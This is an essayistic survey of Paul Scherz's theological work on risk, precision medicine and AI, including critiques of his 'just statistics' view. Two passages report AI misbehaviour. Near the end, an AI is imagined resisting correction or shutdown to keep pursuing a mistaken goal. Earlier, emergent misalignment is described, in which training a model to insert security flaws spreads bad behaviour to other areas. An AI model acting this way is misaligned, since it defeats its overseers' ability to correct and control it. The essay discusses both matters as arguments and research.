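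Suppose a woman is offered a good job in a distant city while her father is ill. A strict calculator would assign a value and a probability to each possible future and compare the totals. A fatalist would say that whatever happens will happen. A prudent person in Scherz's sense would ask what she owes her father, what the job would allow her to do, and how long the doctors think he may live. Then she would decide, and if things went badly, she would not take that as proof that she had chosen wrongly.

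Trust in providence allows her to stop there. For Scherz, this trust is the belief that God will support people through suffering and can bring good out of well-intentioned actions. It does not mean that they will avoid harm, and they still have to take due care of their families and their work. Law & Liberty's reviewer comes closer to fatalism in paraphrasing the idea, writing that people choose freely but could not have chosen otherwise. If that were Scherz's position, deliberation and prudence would have little point.

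He calls a community that lived this way an Epimethean society. In Greek myth, Prometheus, whose name means forethought, has a brother, Epimetheus, who accepts Pandora and her jar without thinking ahead. Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic, had already made Epimetheus a hero in 1971, describing him as a man who hopes for gifts from others, while Prometheus plans and controls. Scherz's Epimethean society rests on hope and trust in God and other people, and it encourages virtues that reduce many risks at once.

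The Law & Liberty reviewer finds the book most useful to anxious individuals but doubts that this would work for a whole society, and thinks most Americans would find an entirely new social order built on it too strange to understand. Scherz also complains that politics has become a contest over which risks to fear, and wants it to pursue human goods. But citizens disagree about those goods at least as much as about risks, and a shared estimate of how many people a policy would save sometimes gives them a starting point.

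Other reviewers were warmer. One in *Theology* praised the depth of the book's work on both theology and risk, and another, in the *Journal of the Society of Christian Ethics*, recommended it to readers with a strong background in at least one of its traditions, such as Thomism or Stoicism. Catherine Moon's *Review of Tomorrow's Troubles* appeared in the *Journal of Moral Theology* on 29 July 2026. Scherz sat on the board for Moon's doctoral examinations in 2021, according to his curriculum vitae.

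### Precision medicine and the healthy patient

In *The Ethics of Precision Medicine* (2024), Scherz returns to clinical medicine. Precision medicine uses genetic and other data to predict disease and to fit prevention or treatment to groups or individuals. It grew out of what enthusiasts called personalised medicine. Juengst and McGowan (2018) explain that the earlier name went with a promise to give patients more responsibility for their health. As risk estimates came to combine many factors and need expert interpretation, the emphasis moved to giving clinicians better tools and more authority.

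Even a precise estimate describes a group. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack over ten years, and a drug reduces that risk by a quarter, to 7.5 per cent. About 100 of them would have a heart attack without the drug, and about 75 with it.

| What happens over ten years if all 1,000 take the drug | People |
|---|---|
| No heart attack, and would not have had one anyway | 900 |
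| Heart attack despite the drug | 75 |
| Heart attack avoided because of the drug | 25 |

When 1,000 people take the drug for ten years, it prevents a heart attack in 25 of them, or one in 40. The other 975 take it without this benefit, and nobody can tell which 25 benefited. If the drug caused muscle pain in 5 per cent of patients, 50 people would have it, twice as many as avoided a heart attack.

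The case for prevention is still strong. Across a million such people, the drug would prevent 25,000 heart attacks, some of them fatal and without warning. When they started the drug, each of the 975 had the same chance as everyone else of being among the 25, so their pills were no more wasted than insurance on a house that never burns down. The table may also understate the benefit. A drug that slows a disease could postpone a heart attack from the twelfth year to the fifteenth, which a ten-year count would miss.

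Scherz accepts prevention in clear cases, such as drugs for people with hereditary high cholesterol and extra screening for women with a family history of breast cancer. He is concerned that as medicine looks for more risks in more people, patients who used to think of themselves as healthy live with anxiety and may suffer side effects from treatments they did not need. The choices can be hard even when the risk is high, as it is for women with a harmful mutation in the BRCA1 gene. D. Gareth Jones (2025), in the *Book Reviews* section of *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, cites estimates that 55 to 72 per cent of these women develop breast cancer, against 13 per cent of women in general. Many women with the mutation reasonably choose to have their breasts removed, but if all of them did, 28 to 45 in every 100 would have the surgery to prevent a cancer they would never have developed.

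Scherz compares clinicians who defer to risk scores to airline pilots who rely so heavily on automated systems that they miss an error. A doctor's skill lies partly in translating a group's risk into advice for one person, who may be frail, afraid of side effects, or already taking six other drugs. Doctors who defer to a score get less practice at this. The pressure to defer increases if insurers or hospitals pay doctors by how many patients reach a target. Scherz also expects institutions that want to cut costs to watch patients more closely. He has also written about AI in Catholic health care.

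His practical advice in the 2025 webinar is fairly modest. Doctors should use risk scores to find and treat only people at high or very high risk, and should calculate risks only for conditions with a highly effective treatment. Institutions should not attach penalties to the predictions, for instance by changing what they reimburse. Software should give doctors more information and things to consider.

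The first of these recommendations has a drawback. Suppose another 100 people have a 30 per cent risk of a heart attack. Treating only them means treating about 13 people for each heart attack prevented, rather than 40. But it prevents only seven or eight of the 130 heart attacks expected in the two groups together, while treating everyone would prevent about 32. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for this problem, in which a large number of people at moderate risk can produce more illness than a small number at high risk. Scherz responds partly by arguing that medicine is the wrong tool for the larger group. He argues that effective disease prevention ultimately depends on social conditions, according to the publisher's description in Tomlinsons' *The Ethics of Precision Medicine*. Cleaner air or safer streets, for example, can lower everyone's risk without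 turning people into patients.

### What medicine is for

These recommendations rest on Scherz's view of health as the absence of any pain or discord that draws a person's attention to the body. Word on Fire's *The Unexpected Risks of Precision Medicine* (2025), a largely admiring review, offers two counterexamples. A barely conscious patient on morphine may feel nothing wrong while dying of cancer, and a hypochondriac may feel dreadful with nothing physically wrong. The reviewer prefers the theologian Germain Grisez's definition of health as functioning well as an integrated whole of mind and body.

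This disagreement about what health is matters more than the review suggests. If health is the absence of felt trouble, a man with high blood pressure and no symptoms is healthy, and Scherz can say that medicine has made him a patient. But if health is good functioning, his doctor can reply that his arteries are already working badly. The reviewer also worries that phrases such as "one's tool", used of the body, could suggest that a person is separate from his or her body. Scherz rejects that view, and in 2018 he had accused the surveillance paradigm of encouraging it.

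Scherz recommends replacing endless risk reduction with what the Greeks called regimen, a steady way of eating, sleeping and exercising. He draws on early Christian writers such as Clement of Alexandria and the Desert Fathers, who used such habits to form character. He does not want regimen to become guilt-ridden calorie counting. He also wants room for "slow medicine", which gives people time and care without trying to maximise efficiency. His example is Mercy House, a home for children run by Franciscan nuns from Uganda. He concedes that such places need particular kinds of staff, carry a risk of abuse and are not an easy policy solution.

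Jones recommends the book but would have liked more on the ethical problems of specific technologies, and warns that readers who want a critique of particular treatments will be disappointed. The omission matters because the balance of benefit and harm varies greatly between tests. A cheap drug for inherited high cholesterol and a genetic score for a disease with no treatment both involve risk prediction, but by Scherz's own criteria the first would be acceptable and the second would not. In a March 2026 lecture at New York University, *Diagnosing Dignity in the Era of AI*, Scherz (2026) still argued in general terms that predictive medicine can turn health into endless risk management and place both patients and clinicians under institutional control.

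## Work on artificial intelligence

Scherz published his first short articles on AI and robots in 2017 and 2018, while he was also writing about gene drives and genetic risk. A longer article from 2022, "Data Ethics, AI, and Accompaniment", warns that the growing use of data could depersonalise Catholic health care. Pope Francis used the word "accompaniment" to mean staying close to people through their difficulties. Even if better data removed a program's bias, it would not provide that closeness to a frightened patient.

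Scherz described what such software leaves out when he addressed the American bishops in 2025. According to National Catholic Register's *U.S. Bishops Receive Briefing On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told them that doctors and nurses do much besides analysis, including persuading reluctant patients to accept care, encouraging people with chronic diseases, and adjusting treatments to fit complicated lives.

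His 2024 article in *Theological Studies*, "AI as Person, Paradigm, and Structure," surveys theologians' thinking about AI. Scherz argues that AI has forced theologians to look beyond the common instrumentalist view that a technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. Each term in the title stands for one way they have done so.

"Person" refers to work on whether an AI has the qualities of a person, which would affect whether anyone could befriend or wrong it. "Paradigm", a term that recalls the technocratic paradigm, refers to AI's effects on character. A manager who spends her days reading productivity scores may come to see her staff as scores, even if the figures are accurate and she means well. "Structure" refers to structures of sin, the Catholic term for social arrangements that draw people into injustice. If a bank trains a lending program on decades of discriminatory decisions,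 the program may continue the discrimination even though nobody now at the bank intends it.

Theologians had mostly responded with ethical principles, better communities and personal virtues, but Scherz concludes that none of these fully answers the criticisms. This includes virtue, the remedy he had favoured in *Science and Christian Ethics*, since an honest programmer can still inherit the bank's data.

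### The AI Research Group

Scherz has done much of his work on AI with the AI Research Group, in which North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists study AI at the invitation of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. He was a lead author and editor of both of the group's books. He edited *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld and Jordan Wales, and *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) with Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center. Both books are joint works of scholarship, not official Church teaching.

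*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* finds that researchers' definitions of intelligence often reduce understanding to manipulating symbols and intelligence to solving problems effectively. The group prefers an older philosophical tradition, in which intelligence is first of all the experience of understanding something, as when a person suddenly sees the point of a joke or a proof. Action follows as a response to what the person has understood.

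In the book *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Scherz, Green and their co-authors think that many critics of AI defend the wrong kind of freedom. If freedom means an absence of interference, the safest person is one nobody can influence, but that person would have no friends, teachers or colleagues. People usually want someone to act with and a good reason to act.

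### Freedom for the good

The group takes its account of human agency, the capacity to deliberate, choose and act responsibly, mainly from Aquinas. Everyone wants to flourish, but people usually have to choose between smaller goods, such as a job with higher pay and one with more room for creativity. The intellect works out which of them leads to a fuller life. The will still has to make the choice, and it can fail, as when someone sees the right thing to do but is too frightened or lazy to do it.

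On this view, freedom is the ability to pursue the good well. The group takes the phrase "freedom for excellence" from the Dominican theologian Servais Pinckaers, who compared this freedom to learning the piano. Even if nobody stops them, beginners are not free to play a sonata until they have practised.

Skill alone does not make an action good. Aquinas distinguished craft, which produces something outside the person, from moral action, which aims at a good life. The group points out that a person can use medical skill to poison as well as to heal. AI that makes people more productive therefore does not automatically give them more agency in this moral sense.

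The group also argues that dignity does not depend on performance. People who are asleep, in a coma or severely disabled may be unable to deliberate, but they keep their full dignity because it comes from human nature. By the same reasoning, an AI could outperform human beings without acquiring the dignity of a person. The argument is less persuasive to someone who doubts that human nature has a built-in purpose. The group also draws on Greek and Roman philosophy, which it hopes will reach such readers.

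### Can an AI be an agent?

Companies already sell "AI agents" that can do tasks such as choosing flights and booking hotels. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. The group accepts this as a definition for engineers but denies that current AI has responsible agency.

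The group argues that human beings deliberate about their goals as well as how to reach them, and may adopt a child or go on hunger strike, neither of which helps them to survive or reproduce. For an AI, the group writes, "the ends are never at stake, only the means", because its developers set its goals and it cannot refuse a task they have programmed it to do.

The rest of the case concerns inner life. The group thinks AI produces suitable words without grasping what they are about, like the man in a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. The man sits in a sealed room and knows no Chinese, but he looks up the right characters to send out in reply to Chinese questions. People outside would think someone in the room understood the language.

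The argument about goals is the weaker of the two. Chatbots often refuse requests, although the group could reply that developers trained them to. It would be harder for the group to explain why training can produce conduct that no developer chose. The researcher Tim Hwang describes one example, "emergent misalignment", in The Pillar's *Live updates* (2026), a running commentary by several experts on Pope Leo XIV's letter about AI. Researchers have found that a model trained to do one bad thing, such as adding security flaws to software, can start to behave badly in other areas too.

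Scherz, Green and their colleagues acknowledge that an AI's action can be difficult to trace to a particular piece of code or data. But if developers are surprised by what a system pursues, they have not fully determined its ends. The system can be outside their control even if it lacks conscience and free choice.

### Manipulation, lost skills and a faster pace of life

The applied part of the book focuses on AI that other people impose. It sets aside cases in which people choose to give up some control, such as riding in a self-driving car. Many real cases fall in between, such as that of an employee who uses AI because all her colleagues do and she fears she will look slow without it.

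The group first considers manipulation through nudging and surveillance capitalism, both of which Scherz had discussed in *Tomorrow's Troubles*. It then turns to the loss of skill, which it connects with the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. Taylor broke industrial jobs into standard steps in a fixed order. This raised output, but workers could come to feel like cogs in a machine.

Algorithmic governance, in which institutions use computed predictions about people to steer their conduct, is part of the longer history of bureaucracy. The group does not simply condemn bureaucracy, because medicine needs hospitals and scholarship needs universities. But impersonal rules can crowd out prudence, and people in very large organisations may never see the effects of their decisions. Someone stuck in an automated phone system, for example, cannot find anyone who is responsible.

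The group cites the historian Theodore Porter, who showed that officials adopted numerical procedures partly because the public wanted transparent decisions and did not trust official judgment. This history also counts against the group's preference for prudence, because an official with wide discretion may be prejudiced, and a published rule at least gives a rejected applicant something to check. The group's complaint is most convincing when nobody can explain an algorithm's result or has the authority to change it.

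The book discusses misinformation alongside "rapidification", Pope Francis's term for the quickening pace of life and work. Email saved people from typing and posting letters, but it also produced many more messages that needed a reply. The group expects AI to enlarge bureaucracy in a similar way, by making it easier to demand reports and monitor employees. The comparison is inexact because AI, unlike email, can also write the replies.

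The remedies begin in chapter 9 with Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of thought on work, the economy and politics. Chapter 10 covers regulation to protect human agency. A right to have a human official review an automated refusal would fit here. Chapter 11 covers ways of programming AI and organising its use that would strengthen human agency. Software that showed a doctor the evidence and left the decision open would fit this chapter. The group believes that AI can aid human agency if it is better designed and institutions are fairer. Law and institutions have a much larger part in these remedies than in Scherz's earlier programme for scientists, which started with prayer and self-discipline.

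### The address to the American bishops

On 12 November 2025 Scherz briefed the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops at its autumn meeting in Baltimore. Gina Christian (2025) gives the fullest account in *AI offers the church an ‘evangelical opportunity,’ scholar tells U.S. bishops*. Scherz grouped AI's ethical problems under justice, encounter and work, and said the list was incomplete.

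On justice, Scherz warned that AI can repeat past wrongs recorded in its training data. For example, early genetic studies mostly recruited middle-class people of European descent, so medical tools built on their data may serve other patients less well. He also thought that relying too heavily on AI could cause injustice in hiring, insurance and law.

In Pope Francis's teaching, encounter means a personal meeting with another human being, especially one who is suffering. Companies now sell chatbots that offer friendship, advice and romance, which Scherz called "only a simulacrum of encounter". A friend will object when someone is making a mistake, but a program trained to please tends to reflect its user, which is most dangerous when the user wants to do harm. Scherz referred to recent suicides of teenagers who had used AI applications, though he acknowledged that such cases were rare. He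 was also concerned about losing the daily contact through which people learn solidarity, a loss that is more common and less visible.

In Catholic teaching, people develop their abilities and virtues through work and contribute to the common good, so Scherz was concerned about more than lost income. He feared that AI could take away jobs and also threaten the dignity of those who kept theirs, as factories did in the early twentieth century.

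He then applied these ideas to the Church's institutions. He said AI could help hospitals collect medical records and schools run drills, but students who let it write their essays would miss the thinking that writing demands. He had a similar concern about priests using AI to write homilies, because preparing a homily makes a priest engage with Scripture. Priests have borrowed from printed sermon collections for centuries, but AI makes it easier to avoid writing their own.

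Scherz was still hopeful. In its summary of the meeting, the U.S. bishops' conference (USCCB) quoted his closing thought that AI has made people ask what it means to be human and that the Church can offer answers.

### "Just statistics"

Scherz told the bishops that AI is at its core "just statistics", a phrase he had heard from a researcher. He explained that programs find patterns too subtle for people to detect in huge amounts of data, and use these patterns to make probabilistic predictions. He said that human beings do not think by statistical inference or speak by predicting the next most likely word.

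This fairly describes the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, but it is incomplete for later models. Developers also have those models attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed, so the models learn what works in addition to what people have tended to write.

The word "just" is more misleading, because it suggests narrow limits on what such systems can do. Anyone who took "just statistics" as a forecast of performance would have been badly wrong within a year, since by late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how it was found, and a computer can check every step, so a process that works with probabilities can produce a certain result. Scherz did not deny that AI was powerful, and he praised AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

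He also said that AI does not understand the meaning of the symbols it manipulates. If understanding is an ability, shown by solving new problems and finding mistakes, the proofs are strong evidence that AI has some. If it is a conscious experience, as the AI Research Group holds, no proof could settle the question, just as no correct answer could show that the man in Searle's Chinese room knew Chinese. Under the second definition, new results could not refute Scherz's claim, but nobody could use the claim to predict what AI will be unable to do.

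*Reclaiming Human Agency* says that AI can only mimic human originality by remixing learned patterns. But mathematicians also build new proofs from known methods, and a correct solution to an open problem is new by any ordinary standard. The group could reply that by originality it means the power to begin something freely, but that is a claim about freedom, and the novelty of a proof has no bearing on it.

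A similar dispute followed the publication of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's first encyclical, in May 2026. In The Pillar's commentary, Charles Camosy, who had interviewed Scherz about risk, noticed a tension between two consecutive paragraphs. In the first, Leo writes that developers cultivate AI systems more than they build them, and that basic scientific questions about how the systems work remain open. In the second, he writes that AI's power "remains entirely tied to data processing". Camosy objected that this was a technical claim on which experts disagree. Joe Vukov, a contributor to *Reclaiming Human Agency*, answered that the Church's view of human intelligence has empirical consequences, and that the claim would turn out to be true. However, if "data processing" covers everything a computer does, the claim is true by definition and implies nothing about the limits of AI.

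### Control of the technology

Commenting on the encyclical, Scherz said that the Pope was not calling for a ban on the technology and was focused on who controls it, according to the University of Notre Dame's summary of a news item.

The encyclical applies this concern to alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values. It calls for open discussion of the ethical frameworks developers use and for shared standards of social justice for judging those frameworks. In National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026), the philosopher Steven Umbrello calls this the encyclical's most original contribution, because a few companies could otherwise build their own moral outlook into systems that everyone uses.

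The Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab announced in August 2025 that Scherz would be one of its three programme chairs. Each chair receives $100,000 a year, for a renewable three-year term, for a research programme that fits the lab's mission, according to Laura Moran Walton in *Meng Jiang, Paul Scherz, and Tim Weninger named ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab*. IBM, which sells AI systems, has committed $20 million to the lab, so it helps to fund Scherz's post even though he is a critic of commercially driven science. The announcement does not mention any right for IBM to approve research before publication.

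### Neither paradise nor extinction

Scherz told the bishops that commentators tend to predict either a paradise of unlimited resources or a disaster, whether mass unemployment or human extinction caused by a rogue AI. He thought the future would probably lie at neither extreme. ThinkND similarly describes his Notre Dame talk, *Catholicism’s Humanist Perspective on AI*, as going beyond "utopia versus apocalypse".

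In 2026, warnings of disaster became harder to dismiss as punditry. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that by September close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Green, Scherz's co-editor, said that the judgment of the people closest to the technology "should be very respected". Later that month, Pope Leo told journalists that he could still sleep at night but cautioned against dismissing warnings about risks to humanity, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026).

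Scherz could accept all this and still think extinction unlikely, but an unlikely event can deserve a great deal of attention if it would be bad enough. A 5 per cent chance of extinction would be consistent with his forecast, and few people would board an aircraft that had a 5 per cent chance of crashing. The prudence he recommended for gene drives would also be appropriate here.

*Reclaiming Human Agency* has a chapter on future possibilities, but it is mainly about how institutions and companies use AI on people. Loss of control and alignment are not main subjects of Scherz's work, and press accounts of the address report no argument that a rogue AI is improbable.

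The usual argument about loss of control applies even to an AI that is not conscious and does not choose freely. A system might competently pursue a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. If they tried to correct it or switch it off, it could act to prevent them, because being switched off would stop it from reaching the goal. Russell, whose textbook definition of an agent the group finds too narrow for human beings, has made this argument for years, and it depends only on that narrow definition. The danger would be just as great even if the group is entirely right that AI lacks responsible agency.

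Scherz's forecast is closer to that of researchers who expect gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. Many of Scherz's concerns do not depend on how fast this happens. In 2025 a lonely teenager could already rely on a chatbot, and an insurer could already use a biased score. Speed matters more to what he says about work, since a trade can shrink over thirty years by no longer taking apprentices, but a collapse within three years would leave mid-career workers with skills that nobody will pay for.
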